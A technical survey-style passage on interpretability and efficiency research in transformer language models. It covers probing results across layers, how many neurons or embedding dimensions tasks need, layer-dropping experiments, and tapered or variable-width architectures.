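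To compare the originals with their partners at a given layer, they find each sentence's nearest neighbor within one set. They then check how close the partners of those two sentences are in the other set, where rank 1 means nearest. The similarity is

similarity = 1 − (R₁ + R₂) / N²

where N is the number of pairs, R₁ is the sum of the ranks when the search starts from the originals, and R₂ is the sum when it starts from the partners. If the two sets are unrelated, the average rank is about N/2, so each sum is about N²/2 and the similarity is 0. If the nearest neighbors always match, each sum is N and the similarity is almost 1. The scale is generous in between. With 2,000 pairs, a similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an average rank of about 300.

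For sentences with the same tag sequence, similarity was above 0.7 at every layer when the researchers joined the vectors of the last six tokens end to end. When they averaged the tokens instead, which discards word order, similarity was lower but still above 0.4. For paraphrases, similarity was low in the early layers and high in the central ones, and it fell clearly only at the last layer. Qwen2-7B and Gemma 3 12B gave broadly similar results, although in Gemma the paraphrases became similar at earlier layers and then somewhat less similar.

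This resembles the 2020 contrast, and neither fine-tuning nor the [CLS] vector can explain it. Information about each word's grammatical class is present from the first layer, while information about the meaning of the whole sentence appears later. But both measurements concern whole sentences, so the difference comes from the kind of information rather than from whether the label belongs to a word or a sentence. Similarly, in BERT, a probe could detect verb tense from a low layer but needed a higher one to detect swapped clauses.

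Part of the early difference comes from how the pairs were built. Sentences with the same tags often have "the" or "a" in the same positions, and a word's own vector already contains most of the information about its tag. The paraphrases were built to use different words in a different order, so vectors that mostly reflect individual words must start out dissimilar. A fairer test of timing would use pairs with equally little overlap in vocabulary. The sentences also had at most ten words each.

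Acevedo and colleagues then tested whether they could remove syntax or meaning from a sentence's vector and leave the other. They represented syntax by averaging the vectors of many sentences with the same tag sequence, and meaning by averaging the vectors of one sentence's translations into six languages. They then removed the part of each sentence's vector that lies along one of these averages. Removing the syntax part cut a linear classifier's accuracy at naming the tag sequence from 85% to 10%, while the share of sentences whose paraphrase ranked among the three nearest rose from 85% to 90%. Removing the meaning part left the classifier at 85% and cut the paraphrase share to 66%. All of these scores are at the best layer. The separation is only partial, though, because removing syntax also made paraphrases less similar by the neighbor-based measure.

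### How many dimensions a text embedding needs

In newer models, the best evidence on width comes from embedding models, which are usually language models fine-tuned to represent texts as vectors. Each dimension of an embedding is one number in that vector, so it corresponds to a neuron of the output layer.

Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, kept only the first few dimensions of each embedding. Their most detailed results are for gte-Qwen2, a model with 7.6 billion parameters and 3,584-dimensional embeddings. It reads an instruction before each text, such as to classify the sentiment of a movie review. The scores, out of 100, are averages over the tasks in each group.

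| Dimensions kept | Classification | Clustering | Similarity | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.3 | 22.9 | 38.4 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 85.7 | 56.1 | 66.5 | 4.8 |
| 32 | 87.2 | 66.1 | 78.2 | 41.4 |
| 128 | 86.9 | 67.5 | 81.5 | 62.2 |
| 512 | 87.1 | 68.1 | 83.4 | 67.6 |
| 3,584 (all) | 87.2 | 68.4 | 84.8 | 69.2 |

By the 97% rule that Dalvi and colleagues used for neurons, classification needs only eight dimensions, while similarity needs 256 and retrieval 512. The 2020 counts seem to show a similar split, since BERT needed 30 neurons for SST-2, a classification task, and 290 for STS-B, a similarity task. STS-B is also one of the seven similarity tasks here.

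The reasons are probably different, however. The count of 290 likely owed much to the ranking of neurons, since Fukuhata and Kano later needed only two. BERT also read both sentences together, while an embedding model reads each one alone. The score comes from the cosine similarity of the two vectors,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

with no training on the task. No single dimension can contain the answer, because the model doesn't know which sentence the vector will be compared with.

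A rough calculation shows why cosine similarity needs many dimensions. If the values in two vectors behave like independent random draws, the cosine calculated from k dimensions typically differs from the true value ρ by about (1 − ρ²)/√k. For two texts with a true similarity of 0.8, the error is about 0.13 with eight dimensions and 0.02 with 256. An error of 0.13 can easily put two sentence pairs in the wrong order. Retrieval is even more demanding because the right document has to outrank hundreds of others chosen to be similar.

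Classification avoids this problem because a classifier learns how to weight the dimensions it gets. Four of the five classification tasks also have only two labels, so they need just one direction. The number of labels could therefore explain the small counts just as well as anything particular to sentences.

SFR-Embedding-2, another large model that takes instructions, also lost very little on classification with only eight dimensions left. But E5-large, an older and much smaller model that takes only a short prefix before the text, got steadily worse as its 1,024 dimensions were cut. On clustering, it lost about 13 points with 128 dimensions left, while gte-Qwen2 lost less than one.

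The instruction itself may help concentrate the information a task needs into fewer dimensions. Tsukagoshi and Sasano gave gte-Qwen2 the same 10,000 Wikipedia texts with different instructions and estimated the intrinsic dimension of the resulting vectors. This is the number of directions in which the vectors vary locally, and it is estimated by comparing each vector's distance to its nearest neighbor with its distance to the second nearest. The estimate was 22 with classification instructions, 11 with clustering instructions, and 32 to 38 with instructions for retrieval or similarity. The model's weights were also the same each time, so the differences came from the instructions alone. This effect is similar to that of fine-tuning, which also prepares a vector for one task.

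Intrinsic dimension only loosely matches the number of dimensions a task needs, since clustering has the lowest intrinsic dimension but needs eight times as many dimensions as classification under the 97% rule. Embedding models also aren't frozen in the sense used here, because their developers have already trained them on large collections of texts. The low counts therefore don't show that an ordinary decoder stores sentence-level answers in a few neurons.

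### Chosen neurons, random dimensions and principal components

Dalvi and colleagues searched for the best neurons, whereas keeping the first eight dimensions involves no selection. Tsukagoshi and Sasano also tried keeping random dimensions or principal components, which are the directions along which the vectors vary most. For each of the three methods, this table gives the smallest number of dimensions they tested that passes the 97% rule with gte-Qwen2.

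| Task group | First dimensions | Random dimensions | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Clustering | 64 | 64 | 32 |
| Similarity | 256 | 128 | 128 |
| Retrieval | 512 | 512 | 384 |

If eight random dimensions are enough, the answer is available almost everywhere in the vector, and choosing dimensions carefully could only lower the number needed. Finding a minimal set of neurons doesn't show that the answer is so widely available. For SST-2, BERT did well with 30 chosen neurons but poorly with 778 picked at random from correlated groups. Those 778 came from all 13 layers, including low ones that contain little information about the answer, while an embedding comes only from the output.

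A principal component isn't a neuron at all. It is a weighted sum,

z = u · (h − μ)

where h is the full vector, μ is the average vector and u holds one weight for every dimension. Two principal components of gte-Qwen2 can therefore draw on all 3,584 dimensions. In the earlier example of neurons with noisy copies of a two-class answer, ten neurons were right 94% of the time. With 100 such neurons, the first principal component is the average of them all, and it is right more than 99.9% of the time.

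Principal component analysis can also miss information about the labels, because it finds the directions with the most variation without using the labels. If one neuron marks the class with +1 or −1 and another is noise with values in the hundreds, the first component will be almost entirely noise. Real models also have neurons with very large values. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, Li and Subramani found values of around 8,000, and one or two components explained most of the variation. A probe with access to every neuron still predicted inflection with 95.9% accuracy there, so the number of components needed to explain most of the variation is a poor measure of how much information a layer holds.

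The difference between dimensions and components is largest in smaller embedding models. In *When Is 0.1% Enough?*, Kisako, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2026) reduced both the number of dimensions and the number of bits per dimension. The table shows what percentage of its original score each model kept with at most 0.1% of the original storage, using the best combination of dimensions and bits.

| Model | Kept | Classification | Clustering | Similarity | Retrieval |
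|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gte-Qwen2 | first dimensions | 97.8 | 92.9 | 87.1 | 48.0 |
| gte-Qwen2 | principal components | 100.0 | 98.1 | 86.6 | 52.1 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | first dimensions | 99.0 | 92.9 | 94.6 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | principal components | 100.1 | 99.3 | 93.2 | 71.6 |
| Nomic | first dimensions | 69.7 | 28.3 | 62.3 | 5.5 |
| Nomic | principal components | 96.5 | 69.6 | 62.7 | 12.0 |

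On classification, Nomic keeps 96.5% of its score with four principal components but only 69.7% with its first eight dimensions. The information needed for classification lies in a few directions, but those directions combine many dimensions, as with POS tagging in ELMo. A word-level or sentence-level task that needs few principal components may therefore still need many neurons.

Nomic's low scores are partly a matter of size. It has 768 dimensions, so 0.1% of its storage is 24 bits per text, compared with 114 for gte-Qwen2. (The principal components also went through a random rotation, which preserves distances but spreads the variation evenly, so that rounding does less damage.)

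Nomic and Qwen3-Embedding were trained with Matryoshka representation learning, which is meant to make their first dimensions useful on their own. This training doesn't explain the results in the table, since gte-Qwen2 didn't have it and far outperforms Nomic. Kisako and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Takeshita and colleagues, who found that the training helps mainly when very few dimensions remain. In a 2025 study, Takeshita's group randomly removed up to half of the dimensions of text embeddings and saw only minor losses in retrieval and classification. Dalvi and colleagues used clustering to remove a much larger share, 85% of BERT's neurons.

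Researchers have also used probes restricted to a few neurons, like those from 2020, on decoders. Gurnee and colleagues published case studies of this approach in 2023 under the name sparse probing. In a small study, Bollepally, Muralee and colleagues (2026) tested whether two frozen decoders with a billion parameters each distinguish idioms ("bite the bullet") from ordinary sentences ("the dog is outside"). At each layer they averaged the token vectors and kept the 15 dimensions that contributed most to the principal components, so the choice of dimensions didn't depend on the labels.

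With these 15 dimensions, a classifier on Llama 3.2 1B reached 97.5% accuracy in layers 12 to 16, the top of the network. On Gemma 3 1B it did best at layer 0, with 85%, and fell to about chance at the last layer. The Llama result seems to fit the filtering explanation, which predicts that a frozen model will have a strong sentence-level signal in a few upper neurons. But the test had only 40 sentences, so 97.5% means 39 correct. Gemma's score at layer 0, where tokens haven't yet received information from other tokens, also shows that the task is easy to solve from the words alone. Bollepally and colleagues didn't compare the 15 dimensions with the full vector, so their result can't be used to determine a minimal set.

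### Which parts of the 2020 pattern recur

The finding that recurs most reliably in newer models is that word-level information is available in early layers. Linear probes much like those of 2020 show this for inflection in both encoders and decoders. Sentence meaning also emerges in later layers in frozen decoders, at least for short paraphrases. Without fine-tuning, sentence-level tasks don't appear at the very top of newer models, and their position there in BERT seems to depend on fine-tuning through the last [CLS] vector.

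Large embedding models that take instructions also need very few neurons for sentence-level tasks, but only for classification. None of these studies reports that word-level tasks need hundreds of neurons. In the closest experiment, Li and Subramani added a single vector, such as the average difference between "-ing" forms and past-tense forms, to a word's vector. In most models this changed the probe's prediction at least 98% of the time. Inflection may therefore depend on only a few directions in decoders. However, adding a large enough multiple of such a vector would change almost any linear probe's prediction, and a single direction can involve every neuron in the layer.

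None of these studies directly repeats the 2020 comparison, which would require testing both kinds of task on one decoder, with the same kind of input and the same way of ranking neurons. Li and Subramani tested only word-level tasks and gave the probe every neuron in a layer. Skean and colleagues tested only whole texts, as did Tsukagoshi and Sasano. So it is still unknown whether word-level tasks need more neurons than sentence-level tasks in a modern decoder.

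## What happens when layers are removed or narrowed?

The layer and neuron counts so far come from probes. To find out what a model needs, researchers have to change the model. When they remove upper layers, models often lose little performance on tasks with a fixed set of answers but a great deal on multi-step arithmetic. Dalvi and colleagues also proposed making the upper layers narrower, but the evidence for this is mixed.

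### Readable information may go unused

Suppose one direction in layer 9 separates nouns from verbs perfectly, but no later layer uses it. A probe on layer 9 would classify nouns and verbs with 100% accuracy, yet erasing that direction would not change the model's output.

Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested whether models whose syntax is easier to read also handle syntax better. They trained probes on 32 models to recover which words in a sentence depend on each other. One of these probes works like the one in *Derivational Probing*, learning a matrix B such that

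‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ d(i, j)

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the vectors of two words and d(i, j) is the number of links between them in the parse tree. Agarwal and colleagues compared the share of links that each probe recovered with the model's results on BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair contrasts a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one, such as "the girls saw themselves" and "the girls saw herself". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

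Across the 32 models, this probe's scores explained only about 5% of the variation in BLiMP accuracy, which could easily be chance (p = 0.12). The scores were significantly related to accuracy on only one of BLiMP's 13 grammatical phenomena, the agreement of words like "themselves". That may also be a coincidence, because a control probe for word meaning, not syntax, predicted accuracy on irregular word forms.

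The probes did little better on individual sentences. For four difficult sets of sentence pairs, Agarwal and colleagues checked whether the probe found the link that should decide each pair, such as the one between a subject and its verb. In three of the sets, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong in 40 to 60% of cases for most models, while two unrelated coin flips would agree 50% of the time.

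*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that probe accuracy falls when two linked words are far apart or deep in the parse tree, but hardly depends on the probability the model assigns to the words. Probe scores therefore partly reflect how hard the sentence is for the probe.

These results are only correlations. A model could rely on its syntactic information even if differences in probe scores between models have other causes. Removing parts of a model is a more direct test.

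### Dropping layers before fine-tuning

In *On the Effect of Dropping Layers of Pre-trained Transformer Models*, Sajjad, Dalvi and colleagues (2020) removed two, four or six of the twelve layers of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. They fine-tuned the remaining layers on each GLUE task for three passes over the data. To remove six layers, they dropped the top half (layers 7 to 12), the bottom half (1 to 6), the middle (4 to 9) or every other layer. They also tried choosing which layers to drop by their weights or by how little each layer changed the [CLS] vector.

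Dropping the top six layers worked best. It lowered BERT's average score over seven tasks by 2.9 points and XLNet's by 1.8. Dropping the bottom layers worked worst in every model. Dropping only layers 9 and 11 worked better than dropping only the top two. Dropping the middle layers, 6 and 7, lowered BERT's score by about one point but sharply reduced XLNet's performance.

Dropping the bottom layers gives poor results both because those layers are useful and because the remaining layers get unfamiliar input. Without layers 1 to 6, layer 7 receives the output of the embedding layer, which is very different from its input during pre-training. Dropping the top layers doesn't change the input to the remaining layers.

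Dropping the top half of the layers caused a small loss, which seems to conflict with the layer experiment, where most sentence-level tasks needed layer 11 of BERT. This table compares the two experiments, with scores in percent. The probes read the [CLS] vector of a BERT that kept all twelve layers during fine-tuning.

| Task | BERT, probe on layer 12 | BERT, probe on layer 6 | BERT, 12 layers fine-tuned | BERT, 6 layers fine-tuned | XLNet, 12 layers fine-tuned | XLNet, 6 layers fine-tuned |
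|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 90.1 | 86.2 | 92.4 | 90.3 | 93.9 | 92.2 |
| MRPC | 87.3 | 77.5 | 88.0 | 80.2 | 88.5 | 82.8 |
| MNLI | 82.0 | 71.6 | 84.0 | 81.1 | 86.0 | 83.5 |
| QNLI | 90.4 | 83.2 | 91.1 | 87.6 | 90.4 | 88.0 |
| QQP | 91.1 | 85.8 | 91.1 | 90.4 | 90.6 | 90.6 |
| RTE | 66.1 | 62.1 | 67.9 | 65.0 | 65.7 | 65.7 |
| STS-B | 89.7 | 86.4 | 88.8 | 88.5 | 88.0 | 87.5 |

On MNLI, moving the probe from layer 12 to layer 6 lowers the score by 10.4 points, but fine-tuning a BERT with only six layers lowers it by 2.9. Averaged over the seven tasks, the drops are 6.3 points for the probe and 2.9 for the six-layer model.

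The difference arises because fine-tuning a twelve-layer model doesn't require the answer to be complete in [CLS] by layer 6. When the top six layers are removed, the output layer reads [CLS] at layer 6, so training adjusts the first six layers to build the sentence summary there. The probe result therefore shows where a twelve-layer model finishes the task, but doesn't measure how many layers the task requires.

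Sajjad and colleagues also fine-tuned the full model, dropped its top six layers and fine-tuned it again. On MNLI, QNLI, QQP and STS-B, this BERT scored within 0.4 points of the version whose top layers were removed before any fine-tuning. The remaining layers could evidently relearn most of what the top layers had contributed.

For the five tasks with the most stable results, they then looked for the smallest number of layers that kept performance within 1% of the full model's. The table compares these numbers with the first layer that passed Dalvi and colleagues' 99% test.

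| Task | BERT: first layer to pass the probe test | BERT: layers needed after fine-tuning | XLNet: first layer to pass the probe test | XLNet: layers needed after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| MNLI | 11 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| QNLI | 11 | 11 | 7 | 8 |
| QQP | 11 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| STS-B | 11 | 5 | 9 | 5 |

In BERT, QQP and STS-B need about half as many layers as the probes suggested, but QNLI still needs eleven, so some sentence-level tasks do benefit from depth. The exact layer counts are uncertain because Sajjad and colleagues chose them using half of each development set. On the other half, the five-layer BERT for SST-2 lost 1.6 points instead of 1.

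Sajjad and colleagues tested no word-level tasks, but for those tasks the layer experiment with frozen BERT is equivalent to dropping the top layers. Layer 2 produces the same vectors whether or not layers 3 to 12 exist, so the probe would tag parts of speech just as well on a BERT cut off after layer 2.

### Removing layers from larger models

Recent work on larger models mostly compares tasks where the model chooses an answer with tasks where it writes one, rather than word-level with sentence-level tasks. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) removed single layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B without retraining. It tested both models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and scored the same questions in different ways.

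Only the first few layers were critical when the score depended only on which answer had the highest probability, but removing middle or later layers also caused large drops in the score when the model had to write its answer. The questions were the same, so the kind of answer required must affect how many layers appear necessary.

Mathematical reasoning depended on the later layers too. GSM8K is a set of grade-school math problems that models solve by writing out the steps. Removing any one of several layers from Qwen3-8B, including layers 6, 23 and 35, substantially reduced its accuracy on these problems, by more than 50 points in the worst cases. Layer 35 is the last layer, so removing it may damage the final step of turning vectors into words as well as the reasoning.

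In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) tested whether retraining could repair such damage, as it did for BERT. They removed a quarter of a model's layers and fine-tuned the rest on answers written by the original model. Llama 3.1 8B recovered about 90% of its original performance on tasks with fixed answer options, but only 63% on tasks that required writing, such as math, coding and summarization.

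Even training directly on GSM8K problems didn't bring the models back to their original scores. After losing layers, Llama scored 0.9%, and fine-tuning all its remaining weights raised this to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% for the intact model. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4% when intact.

The length of the answer doesn't fully explain the difference. Removing a single layer did fairly little harm to summary writing, but removing one near the middle of Llama sharply reduced its accuracy on problems like "(7 + 5) − 6", even though Shrestha and colleagues checked only the first token of the answer. Arithmetic may need several computations in sequence, and removing a layer leaves less room for them.

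*TELL-TALE* (2025), a method that chooses which layers to remove for each task, also finds that the importance of each layer differs greatly between tasks, so no single ranking of layers fits them all. Removing early layers reduced accuracy on commonsense questions almost to zero, but removing Llama's layer 3 improved its results on a harder version of GSM8K. Knowledge tasks improved more when later layers were removed.

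### A three-step procedure for using fewer layers and neurons

Dalvi and colleagues turned their findings into a way to run BERT and XLNet more cheaply:

1. Stop running the model at the lowest layer where the joined layers stay within 1% of the oracle.
2. Remove correlated neurons from those layers by clustering.
3. Find a minimal set among the remaining neurons, again with a tolerance of 1%.

For POS tagging in BERT, the first step leaves 2,304 neurons and 37 million of the 110 million parameters, and accuracy falls only from 95.2% to 94.8%. The other two steps reduce these to the 300 neurons described earlier.

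| Tasks | BERT: speed-up | BERT: average score before | BERT: average score after | XLNet: speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level | 2.8 times | 93.0 | 92.0 | 6.2 times |
| Sentence-level | 1.1 times | 85.5 | 84.0 | 1.6 times |

The speed-ups are for running the language model itself, and they come entirely from the first step. Word-level tasks use an average of 4.25 of BERT's twelve layers after the embedding layer, which gives a speed-up of 2.8 times (12 divided by 4.25). The same calculation gives 1.1 times for sentence-level tasks.

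Selecting neurons makes the classifier smaller but doesn't make the language model faster, because each layer still has to compute all 768 of its neurons. In one test with 100,000 tokens, the smaller classifier cut the time for ten rounds of classifier training from 50 seconds to 10. That helps if many classifiers share one frozen model, but BERT does far more computation than a linear classifier.

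For sentence-level tasks, dropping layers before fine-tuning saves much more than the three-step procedure, which saves little because it starts from a model that has learned to finish the task at layer 12. Sajjad and colleagues' six-layer BERT has 66 million parameters and halves the running time, but it loses an average of 2.9 points, compared with 1.5 in the table.

Stopping at an intermediate layer also works for some sentence-level tasks in newer models. In *Lightweight Safety Classification Using Pruned Language Models* (2024), Sawtell, Masterman and colleagues detected unsafe requests better with a classifier on a middle layer than with one on the last layer.

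### Should the upper layers be narrower?

Based on the contrast between word-level and sentence-level tasks, Dalvi and colleagues proposed "pyramid-shaped architectures", with wide lower layers and narrow upper ones. They also found that about 95% of the groups of correlated neurons came from a single layer or adjacent layers, and took this as a reason to compress layers instead of removing them.

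Dalvi and colleagues counted neurons in each layer's output vector. Most later experiments keep the size of that vector fixed and vary the inner width of the feed-forward blocks, often together with the number of attention heads.

OpenELM, a family of language models released in 2024, has more attention heads and wider feed-forward blocks in its higher layers, the opposite of what Dalvi and colleagues proposed. *Crown, Frame, Reverse* (Baroian and Notebomer, 2025) reports that OpenELM outperformed similar models after training on half as much text, but that its developers didn't test how much of the gain came from making the higher layers larger.

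Baroian and Notebomer ran such a test on 18-layer models with 180 million parameters. They compared a uniform model with models that widened toward the top, narrowed toward the top or were widest in the middle. All but one of the non-uniform models kept the first and last layers at full width. The non-uniform models all beat the uniform one and ended with similar losses, so the choice among these shapes hardly mattered. Only the uniform model's training was repeated five times, so small differences between the other models could be due to chance.

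Bayat, Behrouz and Courville (2026), in *Tapered Language Models*, found that direction did matter. They divided the layers of a 440-million-parameter model into three groups and varied the inner width of the feed-forward blocks, keeping the total number of parameters the same. They measured the results in perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

| Widest feed-forward blocks | Perplexity |
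|---|---|
| Early layers | 15.96 |
| None (uniform width) | 16.28 |
| Middle layers | 16.61 |
| Late layers | 17.29 |

Perplexity fell further, to 14.44, when the inner width tapered along a cosine curve from 1.5 times the uniform width in the first layer to 0.5 times in the last. A straight-line taper between the same two widths gave 15.96. In each layer, the two tapers differ by at most about 11% of the uniform width, so the gap in perplexity is surprisingly large and the result needs repeating.

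Bayat and colleagues then used the cosine taper in four architectures, each with 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Average accuracy on commonsense tests rose in all eight comparisons, though by at most one percentage point. For the standard Transformer with 1.3 billion parameters, it rose from 56.05% to 56.38%.

In the second half of GPT-2 models, the output of each feed-forward block became more closely aligned in direction with the vector entering its layer. This may explain the gains. The later blocks seem to add less new information and mostly strengthen what is already there, so they may need less capacity.

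This is the best support for the proposal so far, but it isn't a direct test. Every layer of a tapered model outputs a vector of the same width, so the number of neurons in the sense used here doesn't change. Bayat and colleagues also didn't compare word-level tasks with sentence-level ones.

### Narrowing the whole layer

In *Variable-Width Transformers*, Wu, Sieberling and colleagues (2026) varied the width of whole layers, including the attention and the vector that each layer reads and writes. At 500 million parameters, they compared models of uniform width with models that widened with depth, narrowed with depth, were widest in the middle, or were wide at both ends and narrower between them. The last shape worked best, and a version of it beat uniform models at every size they tested, up to 2 billion parameters.

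In the chosen version, layers narrow until three quarters of the way up the network, where they are 30% as wide as in the uniform model, and then widen again. In the 2-billion-parameter model with 40 layers, layer 30 is the narrowest, with a width of 480 instead of 1,600. This agrees with the proposal except at the top of the network.

The wide top layers may be specific to predicting words. A decoder has to choose the next token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 in these models, while a BERT fine-tuned on SST-2 only has to choose between two labels. Narrow top layers could therefore work better in a classifier than in a decoder.

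The narrow layers also worked best when information could bypass them. A layer with a width of 480 reads and changes only the first 480 numbers of each token's vector, and the rest pass unchanged to the next layer wide enough to use them. At 500 million parameters, this design had a loss of 3.099, versus 3.138 for the uniform model. When Wu and colleagues discarded the unused numbers and later put zeros in their place, the loss rose to 3.124. When they used a trained projection instead of zeros, the loss was 3.150, worse than the uniform model. A layer can therefore do less computation even when later layers still use the information it doesn't process.

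*Towards smaller, faster decoder-only transformers* (2024) comes closest to the proposed pyramid. Its LinearGPT model halves the width of the token vectors after every few layers, and no wide connection bypasses the narrow layers. It has 36.4 million parameters and performs competitively with a uniform model of 77.2 million. But the two models differ in both size and shape, so comparing them can't show whether a pyramid beats a uniform model of equal size.

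None of these experiments fully tests the proposal. A full test would compare encoders of equal size on both word-level and sentence-level tasks, some with output vectors of the same width in every layer and some with output vectors that narrow toward the top.

### Why a few useful neurons don't make a layer narrow

A probe reads a finished answer, but computing that answer can take much more space than storing it. For example, a layer that checks whether two 20-digit codes are identical needs access to all 40 digits, even though one neuron can hold the yes-or-no answer. Similarly, a probe can read BERT's answer for QQP from ten neurons, but the layers that produce it need detailed information about both questions.

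The sentence-level counts also cover only the [CLS] vector. At layer 11, a few neurons in [CLS] may already hold a nearly complete answer, but layer 12 can still use the vectors of all the other tokens, and narrowing layer 11 would shrink those vectors too. Each minimal set also serves only one task, while a pre-trained model has to support many tasks, which may rely on different neurons.

The layer-dropping results fit this distinction. Dropping a layer is like narrowing its attention and feed-forward blocks to zero while keeping the vector that passes through at full width. Sajjad and colleagues' six-layer BERT had half the original's blocks, but its [CLS] vector still had 768 numbers at every layer.
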